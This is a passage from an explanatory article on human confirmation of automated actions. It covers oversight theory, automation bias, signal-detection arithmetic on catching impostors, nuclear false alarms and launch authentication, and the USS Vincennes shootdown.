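# Human confirmation of lethal or harmful automated actions, and how it fails against impostors

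## What human confirmation is for, and how its reliability is measured

Human confirmation is a safeguard that requires a person to approve an action before a machine, or an organisation working through machines, carries it out. Armed forces use it for missile launches, banks for large transfers, and software projects for code changes. Its purpose is to catch errors and deception in time to stop the action. How well it works depends on the person's reliability, which can in principle be measured by counting how many of the requests that deserve refusal the person refuses, and how many sound requests the person refuses as well.

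### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in information, selects an action and carries it out. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the particular action, as when a banking app holds a transfer until the account holder taps "approve". With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as a driver does when using cruise control with one foot near the brake. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the individual action. An airbag, for example, inflates automatically within a fraction of a second of a crash.

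These terms are most familiar from the debate about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, used them for robots that deliver force only on a human command, robots that deliver force under an operator who can override them, and robots that need no human input. It also counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter.

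An opinion article in The Cipher Brief on the war in Ukraine shows how limited human supervision can become. Ukraine's Avengers platform, which picks out military targets in drone and camera feeds, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, and people still validate the targets. A single validator working around the clock would have about 50 seconds for each. For the Octopus interceptor drone, which destroys incoming Russian drones, Ukraine does not require a person to approve each shot. The article defends this because waiting for approvals during a mass attack can lead to more deaths than it prevents.

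The label identifies the person's position but not much of what they can do there. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) analyses this using the oracle machine from computability theory, a program that at certain points sends a question to an outside source and continues with the answer. The paper treats the human as the outside source and examines whether their answer can change the output. If the person can only let the machine finish or halt it, the paper calls the arrangement "trivial monitoring". If the machine sends the person one real question and outputs the reply, it is an "endpoint action". If many such questions pass back and forth, it is an "involved interaction". The paper illustrates these with a route planner, where the driver may accept or reject a single route, pick one from several, or help shape the journey from the start.

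Most confirmation steps are trivial monitoring in this sense, even those that engineers describe as having a human in the loop. "Trivial" is used as mathematicians use it, and Chiodo and colleagues grant that a veto can be a crucial safety role. Vetoing also requires less skill than correcting, since a person can recognise that something is wrong without being able to do the task. But someone who can only say yes or no sees little of how the machine arrived at its proposal, and Chiodo and colleagues think people in this passive position are especially prone to fatigue, undue deference and a lack of courage to halt the process.

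### Three questions behind one button

A person who confirms a request judges whether the information is true, whether the requester is who it claims to be, and whether the action is right, often without separating these questions.

Suppose a finance clerk receives an email in which the head of a subsidiary asks for payment of an overdue invoice. The invoice may not exist, or the email may come from a thief. Even if the invoice and the sender are both genuine, the payment may break the company's rules or be unwise. The clerk needs different evidence to check each of these possibilities. The ledger shows whether the debt is real, but not who sent the email. Authentication, a check that a message or person is what it claims to be, addresses identity, but an authentic request can still be a bad one. The clerk could also call the subsidiary on a number from the company directory. This is an out-of-band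 check, which uses a separate channel that the requester does not control.

Three kinds of failure lead people to approve things based on false beliefs. In a false signal, an instrument or message indicates something that is not there, as when burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm. In a misidentification, a person or machine mistakes one thing for another, though nobody is pretending, as when a traveller mistakes a stranger's black suitcase for their own. In an impersonation, an impostor, which can be a person or a system, presents itself to the confirming human as someone or something else, as when a caller falsely claims to be from the bank's fraud department.

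False signals and misidentifications mislead the checker about whether a report is true. Impersonation misleads the checker about who is calling, and usually about the report as well, because someone who believes the caller tends to believe the caller's story. The remedies also differ. A better sensor helps against burnt toast, which affects a smoke alarm in much the same way every time, but an impostor can learn what the checker looks for, supply it, and try again later with an improved version.

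### What the person needs in order to matter

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, begin from the aim of oversight, which they take to be the reduction of risk, and work back to what an overseer must have. They arrive at four conditions:

- causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would avert the harm;
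- self-control: the person can decide on that action and follow through;
- fitting intentions: the person wants to avert the harm.

They define an overseer as effective if and only if all four conditions hold. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

Causal power includes the authority to refuse. Sterz and colleagues exclude what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's objections by default. (A stop button that halts a whole production line at great expense is an unattractive option, but a real one.) In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists the overseer's authority among the things that organisations wrongly take for granted. Its example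 is the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used to standardise school grades in 2020, which left about 40% of students with lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides informing an overseer into three steps: the relevant cue must be available, the overseer must notice it, and the overseer must interpret it correctly. The first step fails when the cue is buried in a log file, the second when it flashes past on a crowded screen, and the third when an untrained overseer mistakes it for a routine glitch. An impostor can interfere with all three steps because the impostor produces part of what the overseer sees.

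Lack of time can keep an overseer from meeting two of the conditions. An overseer with a few seconds may not learn enough to judge, and Sterz and colleagues point out that if the window for an override is short enough, the overseer may not manage to press the button either. They leave competence out of the definition because it is largely knowing what to do and being able to do it, though they doubt that anyone without it could meet the other conditions for long.

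Operators also need a motive to check, and organisations often weaken it. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of a system's outputs. According to the EDPS, operators may let a recommendation stand for fear that it will later prove correct. Sterz and colleagues note that people who expect to explain themselves may pay closer attention, but people who must file a report after every override, and doubt that they could justify it, may stop overriding. An operator in such a system can avoid immediate paperwork, and perhaps an argument, by approving.

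Sterz and colleagues require three of the four conditions for moral responsibility: causal power, knowledge and self-control. So by their account, a person placed at a button without them is not responsible for what follows, whatever the job description says. Chiodo and colleagues borrow the phrase "moral crumple zone" for such a person, who takes the blame while the faulty system stays in use. They also complain that the literature on effective oversight is abstract and does not distinguish between arrangements. The complaint is fair, because "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions are deliberately flexible terms, and an auditor who has confirmed all four conditions still cannot tell how many bad requests the overseer will stop.

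### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or its silence, without using available contrary evidence. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong cue, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because no cue came. A pilot makes the first kind by following an automated checklist and shutting down the healthy engine, and the second by letting the aircraft drift from its altitude because no alarm sounds, although the altimeter shows the drift.

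Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish weak automation bias, in which the user follows the machine without checking readily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the user has seen that evidence and follows the machine anyway. They regard the weak form as a kind of negligence and the strong form as deference, because the user has given the machine more authority than the instruments or their own judgement. This matters for confirmation because putting the contrary evidence in the middle of the screen might help a reviewer who would otherwise not look at it, but would do much less for one who sees it and still defers to the machine.

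An error counts as automation bias only if contrary evidence existed and the user had a fair chance to use it. If every instrument matched the machine's output, following it was at most a mistake. Where an organisation gives people a workload that leaves no time to check, Jovchevski and colleagues attribute the resulting errors to wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. Calling a person with only seconds per case "biased" shifts the blame away from whoever set the pace.

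A closely related problem is complacency, in which the operator stops checking a system because it has always worked. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links it to conditions in which manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Sterz and colleagues observe that it is rational to attend to other things when a system performs reliably, and that operators then become careless after a long run without bad consequences. The EDPS concludes that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even though a human has formally approved it.

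People can also trust a machine too little. Researchers have documented users who reject a machine's advice after watching it fail, even where it does better than people, a pattern called algorithm aversion. A remedy for deference that only taught distrust would lead more users to do this. Measuring both errors therefore requires a separate number for each.

### Catch rate, false refusals and the threshold

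Signal detection theory describes how well an observer tells a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to the overseer of an AI system. It fits a person confirming automated actions just as well, with harmful requests as the signal and legitimate ones as the noise. The catch rate, H, is the share of harmful requests that the person refuses, and the false refusal rate, F, is the share of legitimate requests they refuse. Neither rate means much alone, because a person can get a catch rate of 100% by refusing everything or a false refusal rate of 0% by approving everything.

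In the simplest version of the theory each request leaves the reviewer with an impression of how suspicious it is. Legitimate requests scatter around a low average in a bell curve, harmful ones around a higher average in a curve of the same width, and the curves overlap. The reviewer's sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. One computes it from the two rates:

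d' = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(5%) is about −1.64. When d' is 0, H equals F and the reviewer does no better than a weighted coin toss.

A reviewer's performance depends on both sensitivity and threshold, the amount of suspicion at which the reviewer refuses. Two reviewers with equal sensitivity can behave very differently if one needs more suspicion to refuse. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies of AI assistance usually report accuracy and agreement with the machine, and so miss whether the design of the assistance has moved this threshold. A reviewer with a high threshold may score well for years if almost every request is sound.

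### An invented example

In a made-up example, an office receives 10,000 requests, 10 of them from impostors. One reviewer handles them all with H = 80% and F = 5%, which gives a d' of about 2.5.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests come from impostors. The reviewer catches about 8 of them and misses 2, but also refuses about 500 of the 9,990 legitimate requests. Of the roughly 508 refusals, about 8 are correct, or under 2%. Refusing therefore looks to the reviewer like a mistake nearly every time, and the people whose requests were refused will say so. A colleague who approved all 10,000 requests without reading them would be right 99.9% of the time.

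The same reviewer could move the threshold without becoming any better or worse at telling the two kinds of request apart:

| Threshold for refusing | H | F | Impostors caught, of 10 | Legitimate requests refused | Refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 0.65% | 5 | about 65 | about 7% |
| As in the example | 80% | 5% | 8 | about 500 | about 1.6% |
| Low | 95% | 20% | 9 or 10 | about 2,000 | about 0.5% |

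Which row is best depends on what the mistakes cost. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) describes the threshold as the product of the costs and benefits that the decision-maker attaches to each outcome. In the standard formula, with correct decisions counted as costing nothing, the reviewer should refuse when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from an impostor as from a legitimate requester, where

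β = (legitimate requests ÷ harmful requests) × (cost of a false refusal ÷ cost of a missed impostor)

The reviewer in the example refuses at a β of about 2.7. With 999 legitimate requests for every impostor, that threshold is right only if missing an impostor is about 370 times as bad as refusing a legitimate request. If the office treated the two mistakes as equally bad, the right β would be 999, and a reviewer who used it, with no loss of skill, would catch about 6% of impostors.

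*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility* shows that a person aided by an alarm should use two thresholds, refusing more readily when the alarm sounds and less readily when it is silent. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that a tendency to accept the AI's advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can worsen them when the person is more accurate. Some deference to the machine is therefore good practice. But if an impostor has found a way to keep the alarm silent, deference makes the reviewer less likely to refuse when refusal is most needed.

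Under a two-person rule, a second reviewer of the same quality is added, and a request proceeds only if both approve. If their errors are independent, the pass rate for impostors falls from 20% to 4% (0.2 × 0.2), but almost 10% of legitimate requests now get at least one refusal. If the two reviewers make exactly the same errors, the pass rate stays at 20% and the second reviewer adds no protection. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the pass rate is 12%.

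The benefit of a second reviewer can also be lost if each reviewer relies on the other. Gaube and colleagues examined a hiring process with two designated overseers and found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between them. If each reviewer became less careful because the other was there, and each catch rate fell from 80% to 55%, the pair would let through about as many impostors as one reviewer who catches 80%.

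An impostor who can try repeatedly is more likely to get through. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of getting past the single reviewer, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. If two independent reviewers with that same error rate must both approve, it is about 34%. A catch rate that seems good for one request can therefore be poor protection against a persistent adversary, unless a refusal has consequences for the next attempt.

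Real cases violate nearly every assumption in this arithmetic. The rates change over 10,000 requests because people are bad at long passive monitoring, and a reviewer who meets one impostor in a thousand requests gets little practice at spotting them. An impostor's repeated tries are seldom independent, since a refusal may put the reviewer on guard or show the impostor which detail raised suspicion. Two reviewers share errors when they look at the same screen and the same forged document, and the second may also treat the first one's approval as evidence.

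The most fragile assumption is that d' depends only on the reviewer. It measures how different harmful and legitimate requests look to that reviewer, and an impostor can make them look more alike. If a forgery reproduces every cue the reviewer checks, d' falls to 0 and the catch rate falls to the false refusal rate. In the example that rate is 5%, so nine or ten of the ten impostors would get through, even though the reviewer is as diligent as before. Checking the same cues more carefully would not help, but checking one the impostor doesn't control would, which is the reason for the out-of-band check.

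An office usually doesn't know its own H either. It soon learns about false refusals because the people it refused complain, but some successful impostors are never discovered. To measure H, an organisation has to plant false requests and count how many its reviewers stop. Even then, it has measured the catch rate only against impostors as good as the ones it invented.

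## False missile alarms and the authentication of nuclear launch orders

Faults in nuclear warning systems have several times given officers convincing reports of attacks that were not happening. These alarms show how people judge a false report when they have only minutes, though none was a planned test or involved an impostor. Codes and paired keys guard against a different danger, that someone without authority orders a launch.

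### Petrov's alarm

Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds, and the system registered it as a US missile launch. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the sun, the satellite and the American missile fields had lined up in a way that may not have occurred since the system entered service the year before. The alarm sounded in Serpukhov-15, a secret bunker near Moscow, where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge.

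Petrov monitored the satellite data and reported to his superiors. He controlled no missiles and could not order a launch. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* recounts a 2013 interview in which he recalled that the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". A second launch appeared a minute later, then three more, and the wording on the screen changed from "launch" to "missile strike". No rule limited how long he could think before reporting, but American missiles could arrive in just over 20 minutes, according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who Saved The World, Dies At 77* (2017). He called the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. When nothing had exploded about 23 minutes later, he knew he had been right.

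According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Petrov judged the alarm false mainly because it showed only five missiles. He had learned in training to expect an all-out attack, and five missiles could not cripple the Soviet Union. His reasoning depended on an assumption about American strategy, and it would have led him to dismiss a real attack that opened with a few missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership. He also distrusted the satellites because they were new and he knew they had flaws.

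Physics Today adds that the more reliable ground-based radar showed nothing unusual. But radar could not detect American missiles below the horizon, so it would have picked them up only some minutes after launch. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, which draws on his interview with the Washington Post, says Petrov reached his verdict in less than five minutes and largely on a guess. If that timing is right, the radar readings confirmed his judgement but can hardly have been the basis for it.

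Accounts disagree about how close the event came to a launch. Peace Magazine reports that an alert had already gone automatically to the headquarters of the general staff, so Petrov could contradict the alarm but not withhold it, and others would still have had to decide what to do. The popular version instead credits Petrov alone with preventing a nuclear war. An account on armscontrol.ru concedes that it is unclear who had the authority to launch at that time. Tension was high because three weeks earlier the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. If Petrov had reported an attack, a bad decision would have been more likely, but no public evidence shows how much more likely.

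The military later investigated Petrov's conduct. According to armscontrol.ru, he believed the investigators wanted to blame human error rather than admit that the state had rushed flawed hardware into service. Officers who saw this would have learned that even a correct refusal can harm the person who refuses.

### A simulation on the live displays

Four years earlier, American officers had faced a much more persuasive alarm. On 9 November 1979, a mass Soviet missile raid appeared on displays at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on the continent. It also appeared at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, and at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

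The false alarm came from a software test. According to the U.S. Space Force, the test was a planned simulation of a third world war that should have run on an off-line backup system. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls this a distortion. NORAD never established why the test scenario moved into the live warning display, and its commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received the money.

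This was a false signal in the terms used for confirmation failures, since nobody meant to deceive. It resembled a forgery, though, because the people who wrote the scenario had designed it to look like a real attack. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that earlier false warnings had not looked like one. The display showed the pattern that planners expected, with missiles heading for command centres, bomber bases and missile silos. An officer who judged by the number of missiles, as Petrov did, would have had reason to believe it.

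The officers rejected the alarm because they could check it against other data. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained this to President Carter in a memorandum, which a White House aide forwarded with his own, *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). SAC and the Pentagon received some data directly from the sensors as well as from NORAD's computers, and their staff noticed contradictions within 60 seconds. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles launched from submarines, but the radars that should have detected them and the warning satellites were working normally and showed none. Brown wrote that a conference of senior officers judged the threat spurious less than six minutes after the first alert. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way, perhaps because the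 two figures measure different intervals.

By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him. Accounts conflict over what the nuclear forces did. Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any of them. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs and preparing mentally to launch. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event, but he was answering for the department that had made the mistake.

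### Twos in place of zeros

In May and June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip caused more false alarms. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown reported the false alarms to President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 28 May, false missile counts appeared for six seconds and nobody acted. On 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes, SAC had ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Six minutes after the first false count, the display showed 2,020 missiles. At twelve minutes, the Pentagon's display showed 200, and soon afterwards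 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed. The alert ended after 33 minutes. On 6 June, the false counts returned and the bomber crews started their engines again.

NORAD's staff saw none of this on their own screens, which received the data by another route, and they could not see what their system was sending out. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated for the Senate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), says the command posts all concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of any plausible attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

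The sensors mattered most here too. The American system was designed to detect an attack in two physically different ways. Satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then track the missile by its radar echo. A cloud that triggers an infrared sensor will not produce such an echo, and a broken chip in a communications unit affects neither sensor. Out-of-band checks use the same principle. However, none of these alarms was caused by an adversary. An adversary who knew that officers compare displays, and who could tamper with several of them, would try to make the false attack consistent across them all.

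Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, so the officer had no judgement to make at that point. Hart and Goldwater defended starting the engines early as prudent, because bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape and starting an engine is easy to undo. A low threshold for a reversible step can be sensible if the threshold for an irreversible one stays high. After the two June alarms, SAC told its duty officer to first compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data in most conditions. A NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, records the new rule that SAC would not change its posture until NORAD had expressed confidence in the warning or direct data had arrived.

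Such steps can also continue after the threat has been ruled out. On 3 June the Pentagon's duty officer called a senior conference, partly to make sure that everyone knew there was no attack. Under a standing procedure, the conference triggered the takeoff of the Pacific Command's airborne command post, which left after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat and stayed up for several hours. Other governments might also have noticed such movements. After the 1979 alarm the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and set off a chain reaction, a US defence official would not rule it out.

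*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) notes that accounts of June 1980 differ in places. The best-known story from these years is hard to date. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was telephoned at three in the morning with a report of 250 Soviet missiles, and then again with a report of 2,200. Brzezinski believed that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He waited for confirmation, and a minute before he meant to wake Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated the calls to 9 November 1979, while Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. The first false display that June night appeared at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, which fits the hour of the calls, but Gates blamed exercise tapes, which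 fits the November alarm.

### Authenticating a launch order

If an alarm survived these checks, the next decision would be the president's. The United States keeps many details of the procedure secret, but its outline is public:

1. The president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Advisers would normally join the discussion, but the president does not need their agreement.
2. An officer at the Pentagon's command center reads out a challenge code, and the president answers with the matching code from a card that he carries.
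3. The command center turns the order into a short coded message and sends it to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers.
4. Each crew compares the codes in the message with codes that it keeps in a locked safe. The message also supplies the code that unlocks the weapons.
5. In an underground control centre for Minuteman missiles, the land-based part of the force, two officers must operate their launch switches at the same moment. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second control centre must normally send the launch command as well.

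The president's card guards against someone impersonating the president. A caller who imitated the president's voice perfectly would still not know the right reply. However, a correct reply shows only that the caller has the card, so the protection depends on who is holding it. The codes in the safe guard against forged launch orders, because a stranger who broke into the communications network could not compose a message that the crews would accept.

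The two-person rule guards against insiders. A launch officer who has gone mad or works for an enemy would pass any identity check, because he is a real launch officer. But he cannot launch without a colleague, who must see a valid order too. The armed forces also apply the rule outside launches, so that nobody is alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical codes.

Neither safeguard shows whether the attack that prompted the order is real. If the false display of November 1979 had convinced everyone and the president had ordered retaliation, the order would have been genuine. The codes would have matched, and both officers in each control centre would have correctly found the order valid. The crews see the order but not the satellite and radar data behind it, so the second officer adds no protection against a false alarm.

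The warning therefore has to be checked before the order is given, and there is little time to do so. Hart and Goldwater wanted the officers who judge whether an attack is under way to remain separate from those who direct the response, so that each group would judge independently. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, thought American policy was moving in the opposite direction. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his view, the option to launch during an attack, added to war plans in the late 1970s, weakened the older requirement to confirm that the attack was real. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons does not solve this problem, because the person in control could still believe a false alarm.

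### Hering's question

In 1973 Harold Hering, a US Air Force major training to be a Minuteman launch officer, asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. He was willing to launch on a lawful order, but wanted to know what safeguard existed against an unlawful or deranged one. The Air Force removed him from the course and in effect told him that a launch officer did not need to know. A board recommended his discharge, and he contested this but lost, which ended his military career.

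Hering could have used the codes to verify who had sent an order, but he was asking whether the action would be right, and no code can verify that. The same question arises if the president is sane but badly misinformed.

The Air Force had a serious case, because two officers underground have no intelligence reports or sensor data with which to judge the president's reasons. If every crew could demand reasons, some would refuse valid orders. An enemy might come to count on such refusals, which would weaken deterrence because it depends on the enemy expecting a response. There is also a constitutional objection to letting junior officers decide when the elected commander-in-chief is fit to command.

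This case shows only that the launch crew is the wrong place for the check, and Hering's question also applies to the people above the crew. The officer who exchanges codes with the president verifies the president's identity. Advisers may object, but the procedure does not require their consent. Military law obliges officers to refuse a clearly unlawful order, but a launch message gives a crew almost no information for judging whether the order is lawful. The system's designers enabled several people to stop an impostor but gave nobody a formal veto over a genuine president who is wrong. That may have been the right choice, given how little time a president might have. But it means that the number of people who handle a launch order is a poor guide to how many of them could stop a mistaken one.

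### How much the correct refusals prove

Petrov's one correct refusal is very weak evidence that a human in the loop will catch the machine's mistake, although people usually take that lesson from his story. An officer who caught only half of all false alarms would have had an even chance of catching this one.

Defenders of the American system argue more convincingly that there were several false alarms and people resolved them all. Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war. Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings* cites their findings against critics who say that the false warnings nearly led to nuclear war. Brown found similar reassurance in the 1979 alarm.

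There have been more false alarms than the famous ones. In October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) records that Odom, who took the call for Brzezinski, wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. In March 1980 the Soviet Union test-fired four missiles, and the possible paths of one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980). Both alarms were misidentifications. In 1995 a Norwegian research rocket set off an alert in Russia. One Western account collected in Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* calls these perhaps some of the most dangerous minutes of the nuclear age, while a senior Russian expert said he had seen no danger at all.

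The alarms of November 1979, 3 June 1980, 6 June 1980 and September 1983 bring the total to seven. If these were independent trials with the same catch rate H, the chance of catching all seven would be H^7, which falls below 5% only when H is below about 65%. So by the usual statistical standard, seven successes out of seven are compatible with a system that misses one false alarm in three.

Hart and Goldwater give a much larger count, of 147 conferences that American command posts held from the start of 1979 to the end of June 1980 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. They report that four alarms went up to the next level, a threat assessment conference, while *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors, the GAO, lists five. None went to the highest level, which would have brought in the president. If all 147 were independent tests of the whole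 system, the same calculation would put the catch rate at 98% or more. That is far more reassuring, but with nearly a hundred evaluations a year, a 2% failure rate would still mean about two failures a year, which is too many.

But the alarms were not independent. The same chip caused the alarms of 3 and 6 June, and by 6 June the officers knew that the system was producing false numbers. All the alarms also happened in peacetime. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the American alarms, argued that officials might have been jumpier if a false alert had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

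Survival also biases the record of false alarms. If one had led to a full nuclear exchange, there might be no archive and few historians left to study it. People who can study the record will therefore tend to find no such failure, whether the catch rate was 99% or 60%. The bias is only partial, since some mistaken launches would have left plenty of people alive to write about them. Any survivors could also still see how often alarms went up a level and how quickly officers dismissed them, which makes the 147 conferences more informative than the absence of a war. Secrecy distorts the record as well. The public learned of the alarm of 28 May 1980 only decades later, and a quick, uneventful dismissal rarely makes news.

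The stronger part of the defenders' case explains why the American alarms didn't convince officers. In 1979 and June 1980, officers checked working sensors that contradicted the false display. That is a reason to expect similar faults to be caught in future, while a run of successes alone would not be. This reasoning doesn't apply to Petrov, who had to decide before the radar could help him.

The record contains only false alarms and no real attack, so nobody knows the false refusal rate, the chance that officers would dismiss a real attack. An officer who had disbelieved every warning since 1960 would have made no mistakes. In June 1980, Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater admired how the controllers had recognised bad data, but they also noticed an air of confusion afterwards and asked whether the same people could have dealt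 with a real attack that followed the false one.

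## Misidentified aircraft: the USS Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Air-defence crews usually have a few minutes or less to identify a real object on their radar, whereas the missiles on the screens in the nuclear false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 did not exist. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had taken for a fighter. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft after classifying them as missiles. These failures were misidentifications, because nobody aboard the aircraft was posing as something else, but the possibility that an enemy might do so made the evidence harder to use.

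### Challenge and reply

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio system through which an aircraft can identify itself. A ship, ground station or another aircraft sends a signal, called the challenge, and a transponder on the aircraft automatically replies with a code. The system has several modes, which can work side by side. Civil air traffic controllers use Mode 3 to track airliners, military aircraft may also reply in Modes 1 and 2, and Mode 4 is encrypted.

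Only the encrypted mode strongly authenticates an aircraft, because an enemy without the key cannot work out the right reply. An unencrypted reply shows only that someone has set a transponder to that code. In the Persian Gulf in 1988, Iranian military aircraft had used all three unencrypted modes and had sometimes flown along airline routes. A civil code could therefore come from an airliner or a fighter imitating one.

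Identification friend or foe (IFF) can show that an aircraft is a friend, but not that it is an enemy. An enemy will not give the right encrypted reply, but neither will a friend whose transponder has broken or a foreign airliner that never had the key.

### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

Iran Air 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai, left Bandar Abbas at 10:17 local time, 27 minutes late. Airlines shared the airport with the Iranian military, which had recently moved F-14 fighters there. When the flight took off, the Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery were already exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats. American commanders had warned ships to expect an attack around the 4 July holiday.

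The cruiser's Aegis combat system, which links radar, displays and weapons control, recorded what its sensors detected and many of the buttons operators pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty used the recordings and the crew's testimony to reconstruct the episode in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

| Local time | Recorded distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Events |
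|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 | Radar detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship announces that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 10:22 | 20 | about 10,000 | The captain holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | Reports of falling altitude begin soon afterwards |
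| 10:24:05 | about 12 | about 12,400 | The captain turns the firing key |
| 10:24:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

All 290 people on board died. The airliner had climbed continuously since takeoff, stayed inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor and replied with the same civil code throughout.

The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat from the air, and he had spent much of that time on the gunboats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed. To keep the other pointed at the boats, the ship made a hard turn at 30 knots, which threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information center, the room from which the crew directed the fighting. General George Crist, whose command covered the Gulf, estimated that Rogers had less than a minute for the decision itself.

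### A climb reported as a dive

The F-14 label probably came from another aircraft's reply. An operator had selected the airliner on his console as it left the runway, but his IFF device accepted replies only from a set distance, which did not update as the airliner moved. He left the distance set to Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have replied in Mode 2 during that time, and that atmospheric conditions that day could have carried its signal to the ship. The operator received a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s and announced it over the internal voice circuit, and a colleague tagged the airliner as an F-14 on the large screen. Aegis never recorded a Mode 2 reply from the airliner.

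The altitude reports were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed air information to the ship's commanders, began reporting that it was descending. He repeated this whenever the circuit was free, and by the end he was shouting. The readout on his console would have shown a steady climb. Fogarty could not establish what went wrong. The coordinator may have swapped altitude with distance, which was falling, or called out distances that others took for altitudes. Three other crew members supported his account, but it was unclear whether they had reached their view independently.

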